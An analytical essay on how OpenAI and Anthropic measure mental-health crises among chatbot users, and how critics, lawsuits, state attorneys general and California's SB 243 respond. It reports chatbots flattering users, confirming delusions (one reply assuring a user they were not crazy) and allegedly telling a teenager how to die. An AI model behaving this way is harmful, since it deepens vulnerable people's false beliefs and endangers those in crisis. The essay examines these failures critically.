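Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who studies young adults' use of technology, told reporters that 0.07% sounds small but can be "quite a few people" among hundreds of millions of users, according to Health Tech World. OpenAI agreed that even a small percentage represents a meaningful number of people, and said it was taking the issue seriously. Nagata also thought AI could broaden access to support, as long as people knew its limits.

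Other clinicians thought OpenAI might be understating the risk. Altman had written that serious problems can arise "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". In the New York Times investigation quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, mental health professionals responded that 5 to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. Among 800 million users, that would be 40 to 120 million people.

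This is consistent with the 0.07%, because being prone to delusions is different from showing signs of psychosis in a given week. If 10% of users are prone to delusional thinking, and they include everyone OpenAI flagged, then about one in 140 of them would be flagged each week. The clinicians' figure is more useful as a warning about product design. If a new model were much more flattering, tens of millions of people might be susceptible to it, even if few had shown signs of psychosis before.

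Zena Burgess, chief executive of the Australian Psychological Society, was concerned about the quality of ChatGPT's help. She said AI should complement human contact, not replace it, and that errors caused by a model's biases and gaps can be "very dangerous, especially in crisis". OpenAI similarly says in its post that it wants ChatGPT to guide people toward friends, family or professionals. If she and OpenAI disagree, it is about how often ChatGPT succeeds.

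Robin Feldman, who directs the AI Law & Innovation Institute at the University of California Law, credited OpenAI with sharing the statistics and trying to improve. But she doubted that on-screen warnings would help much, because a person at risk may be unable to heed them. Casey Newton similarly noted in his Platformer column, *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, that users can easily ignore a hotline number.

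Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, told Newton that the company was exploring easier ways to reach help, such as a button to call a hotline or message an emergency contact. OpenAI later announced in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact. This could help someone who would never phone a stranger, but only if they had named a contact before the crisis.

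Newton, who discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, welcomed the publication but found the totals "disturbingly large". He also related them to a mental health crisis that began before ChatGPT, citing a report that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. OpenAI had made the same argument, writing that emotional distress is "universally present in human societies" and that a growing user base will inevitably include some of it. This explanation surely applies to many flagged users, but it doesn't answer Newton's main question of how many crises chatbots trigger or make worse.

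He also doubted OpenAI's incentives, arguing that it will try to reduce emotional dependence among distressed users while working to make everyone more dependent on ChatGPT for work and entertainment. Gizmodo reports some evidence for this. In October 2025, the same month as the estimates, the head of ChatGPT reportedly told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

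Newton hoped that OpenAI would publish updated data within six months or a year to show whether its changes had made the harms it was tracking less common. More than a year later, OpenAI does not appear to have done so. New rates would only partly show whether the changes had reduced harm, because OpenAI's prevalence figures count what users disclose, not the harm that ChatGPT does.

### Steven Adler's criticism

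Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who analyzed Allan Brooks's transcript, published an essay in the New York Times the day after OpenAI's post. He wanted the company to show its evidence that it had dealt with the mental health problems. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Irina Raicu, who runs the internet ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, discusses the essay and the post together. She quotes an earlier warning from Adler that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company", then points out that OpenAI advertised a 65 to 80% reduction in bad replies in the post's subtitle.

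The warning applies more to the claimed reduction than to the prevalence estimates. A company interested only in good publicity could have announced the 65 to 80% reduction and left out the estimates that led to headlines about a million suicidal users. But OpenAI chose when to publish, and it released its first estimates alongside news of an improvement. It gave no rates from earlier in 2025, when ChatGPT was at its most flattering, so readers could not tell whether signs of psychosis had been more common then.

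OpenAI had anticipated some of the criticism and included caveats and a link to a document with more test results. These make the estimates easier to interpret, but they don't let anyone outside the company check the estimates. To do that, Adler or an independent auditor would need the classifier's error rates and some way to inspect the labeled conversations those rates are based on.

### The response to Anthropic's paper

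Anthropic's disempowerment study counted conversations and gave no number of Claude users, so journalists could not turn its rates into a headline about a million people. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* led with what some users called Claude. These names are examples of authority projection, which was the least common of the study's four amplifying factors at the severe level, appearing in about one conversation in 3,900. The article reports the main rates correctly and makes clear that severe cases are rare.

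The Decoder is less careful when it moves from Claude to ChatGPT. It mentions ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, then says the measured rates "would mean" about 76,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues calculated that number for a hypothetical chatbot, not for ChatGPT. The article also attributes phrases such as "serving Master is the meaning of my existence" to users, but they come from summaries written by a model and may not be exact quotations.

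Adler's warning about flattering disclosures applies less well to this paper, because Anthropic published findings that could embarrass the company. It reported, for example, that conversations with disempowerment potential became more common during 2025 and that users rated them higher than average. The Decoder emphasizes both findings, as well as the finding that the preference model Anthropic tested did not reliably discourage disempowering replies.

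The word "disempowerment" may mislead. In debates about AI safety, it often means that humanity loses influence over the economy or government, which is far more serious than a user sending a text message that Claude wrote. It also suggests that Claude takes power from people, whereas the study found that users mostly ask for the verdicts and scripts they receive. A narrower name, such as "over-reliance", would avoid that suggestion but would fit badly when Claude confirms a false belief the user already held.

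### The lawsuits of November 2025

In November 2025 seven more parties sued OpenAI on claims including wrongful death and negligence, according to PolitiFact. *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (Ortutay, 2025) reports on one of these cases, in which ChatGPT allegedly told a teenager how to die. The suits concern what happened to particular users, and it is unclear whether any of the complaints cites the estimates that OpenAI had published less than two weeks earlier.

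Even if OpenAI's prevalence estimate of 0.15% were exactly right, it would not show whether ChatGPT caused a particular death. Lawyers might find it more useful as evidence of what OpenAI knew. For a death in 2026, they could argue that the company had already estimated that more than a million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning. For an earlier death, they would need to show when OpenAI first had such numbers or could easily have produced them.

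OpenAI's statement on how it handles mental health lawsuits, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, lists the post as further reading about its safety work. The post could help both sides in such lawsuits, since it describes improvements to ChatGPT and also shows how many people the remaining faults might affect.

### The attorneys general and the subpoena

On December 9, 2025, a coalition of 42 US attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and nine other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The letter (Attorneys General, 2025) relies on press reports and court documents about deaths, hospitalizations and domestic violence, and on chatbot replies, including one assuring a user that asking whether they were crazy proved they were not. It does not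 cite OpenAI's estimates.

Understandably, a low rate would not reassure officials who enforce the law. They wrote that a single conversation of this kind with a child would be troubling. They also warned that some replies might break state laws on defective products, consumer protection or unlicensed mental health advice. A company would be violating these laws even if it broke them in only one conversation in 10,000.

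Several of the letter's sixteen demands would create new kinds of public record, but none would require an estimate of prevalence. Companies would log incidents publicly, set deadlines for responding (such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs), tell users who had received potentially harmful replies, and publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy. They would also explain when they report conversations about self-harm or violence to professionals, the police or parents. The attorneys general asked for commitments by January 16, 2026.

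The log would be hard to keep under the letter's definitions. The letter defines a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, which would include a wrong train time. A company with 100 million daily conversations and Claude's rate of severe reality distortion potential could face tens of thousands of entries a day, even if it logged only severe cases. Investigating that many properly within 24 hours would require a very large staff.

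Complaint statistics would miss many of the people who most need help, because users who have adopted false beliefs tend to like the conversations that misled them. Complaints to a company could fall because its assistant had improved or because it had become more persuasive.

Several states went further in June 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the safety of its users. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and promised to respond "constructively". It is unclear whether the subpoena mentions the estimates. If investigators did ask about them, they could demand the sample sizes and error rates that OpenAI left out of its post.

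### What California will count

New York and California were the first US states to introduce special rules for AI companions, as The Decoder notes. California's law, SB 243, passed in 2025 and requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts that includes referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state each year how many referrals they made. The law defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet a user's social needs, so companies may dispute whether it covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

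The number of referrals measures how often a chatbot directed users to help, not how many users were in danger. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 suicidal users. The first recognizes 900 and refers each one once. The second recognizes only 180 but shows each one the hotline number five times. Both would report 900 referrals, although the first company missed 100 suicidal users and the second missed 820.

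Referrals also include false alarms, so a company whose chatbot shows the crisis line's number whenever someone mentions sadness would report a very high total. A total of zero might be mistaken for a sign of safety when the chatbot never recognizes a crisis. If a company improved its classifier, its total would probably rise even if fewer users were suicidal. The reports would be more informative if they also gave the number of different users referred, the total number of users, and an estimate of missed cases.

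### The people who read flagged conversations

Late in 2026, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* drew attention to what happens after a classifier flags a conversation. It describes a "tiny group" of human reviewers at OpenAI who search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing content. One reviewer, Sarah, felt that she read people's diaries for a living.

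In August 2025, OpenAI publicly described a small team that reviewed the conversations of users planning to harm others and could ban their accounts. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* shows how any human review could alarm people, since many users had assumed that nobody read their chats. In a later statement on privacy, OpenAI said it would build fully automated systems to detect safety problems, and that only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers".

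OpenAI's own estimates show why a small team would struggle. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 people working full time. A team of 50 could read the conversations of 24,000 users, or 2% of the total. The team would also have to read false positives, such as conversations about crime novels, which might delay help for someone in real danger.

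Counting users in crisis is much easier than helping them. OpenAI can estimate prevalence from a sample of conversations weeks after they took place. If its classifier misses 40% of cases, statisticians can correct the total, but they can't identify the people who were missed. A reviewer who reads a suicide plan three days late may also be unable to help. A company could therefore estimate prevalence accurately while helping almost none of the people it counted.

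Allan Brooks's case shows that a company's response can fail even when it doesn't have to detect the problem itself. Brooks contacted OpenAI, but Adler found its replies largely generic or misdirected, including advice on ChatGPT's personalization settings. Adler told Fortune that many people accept that AI makes mistakes but hope that "there are like humans watching the system". In this case, he said, the human safety nets seem not to have worked as intended.

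Alerts to parents could reduce the need for reviewers, but they add steps that can fail. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) reported on tests in which linked parent accounts received no warning after explicit disclosures. A missing alert might mean that the classifier did not recognize the crisis, that its score fell below the threshold for telling a parent, or that the accounts were not yet properly linked. Each fault needs a different fix, and OpenAI could distinguish them by publishing how many test disclosures its system detected, how many it judged serious enough for an alert, and how many alerts it delivered.

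Reviewers would also need to read some unflagged conversations to find out which crises the classifier misses, which may become harder. OpenAI plans to encrypt messages so that even its own staff cannot read them. This would protect users who confide in ChatGPT, but it could prevent the company from checking a random sample of their conversations.
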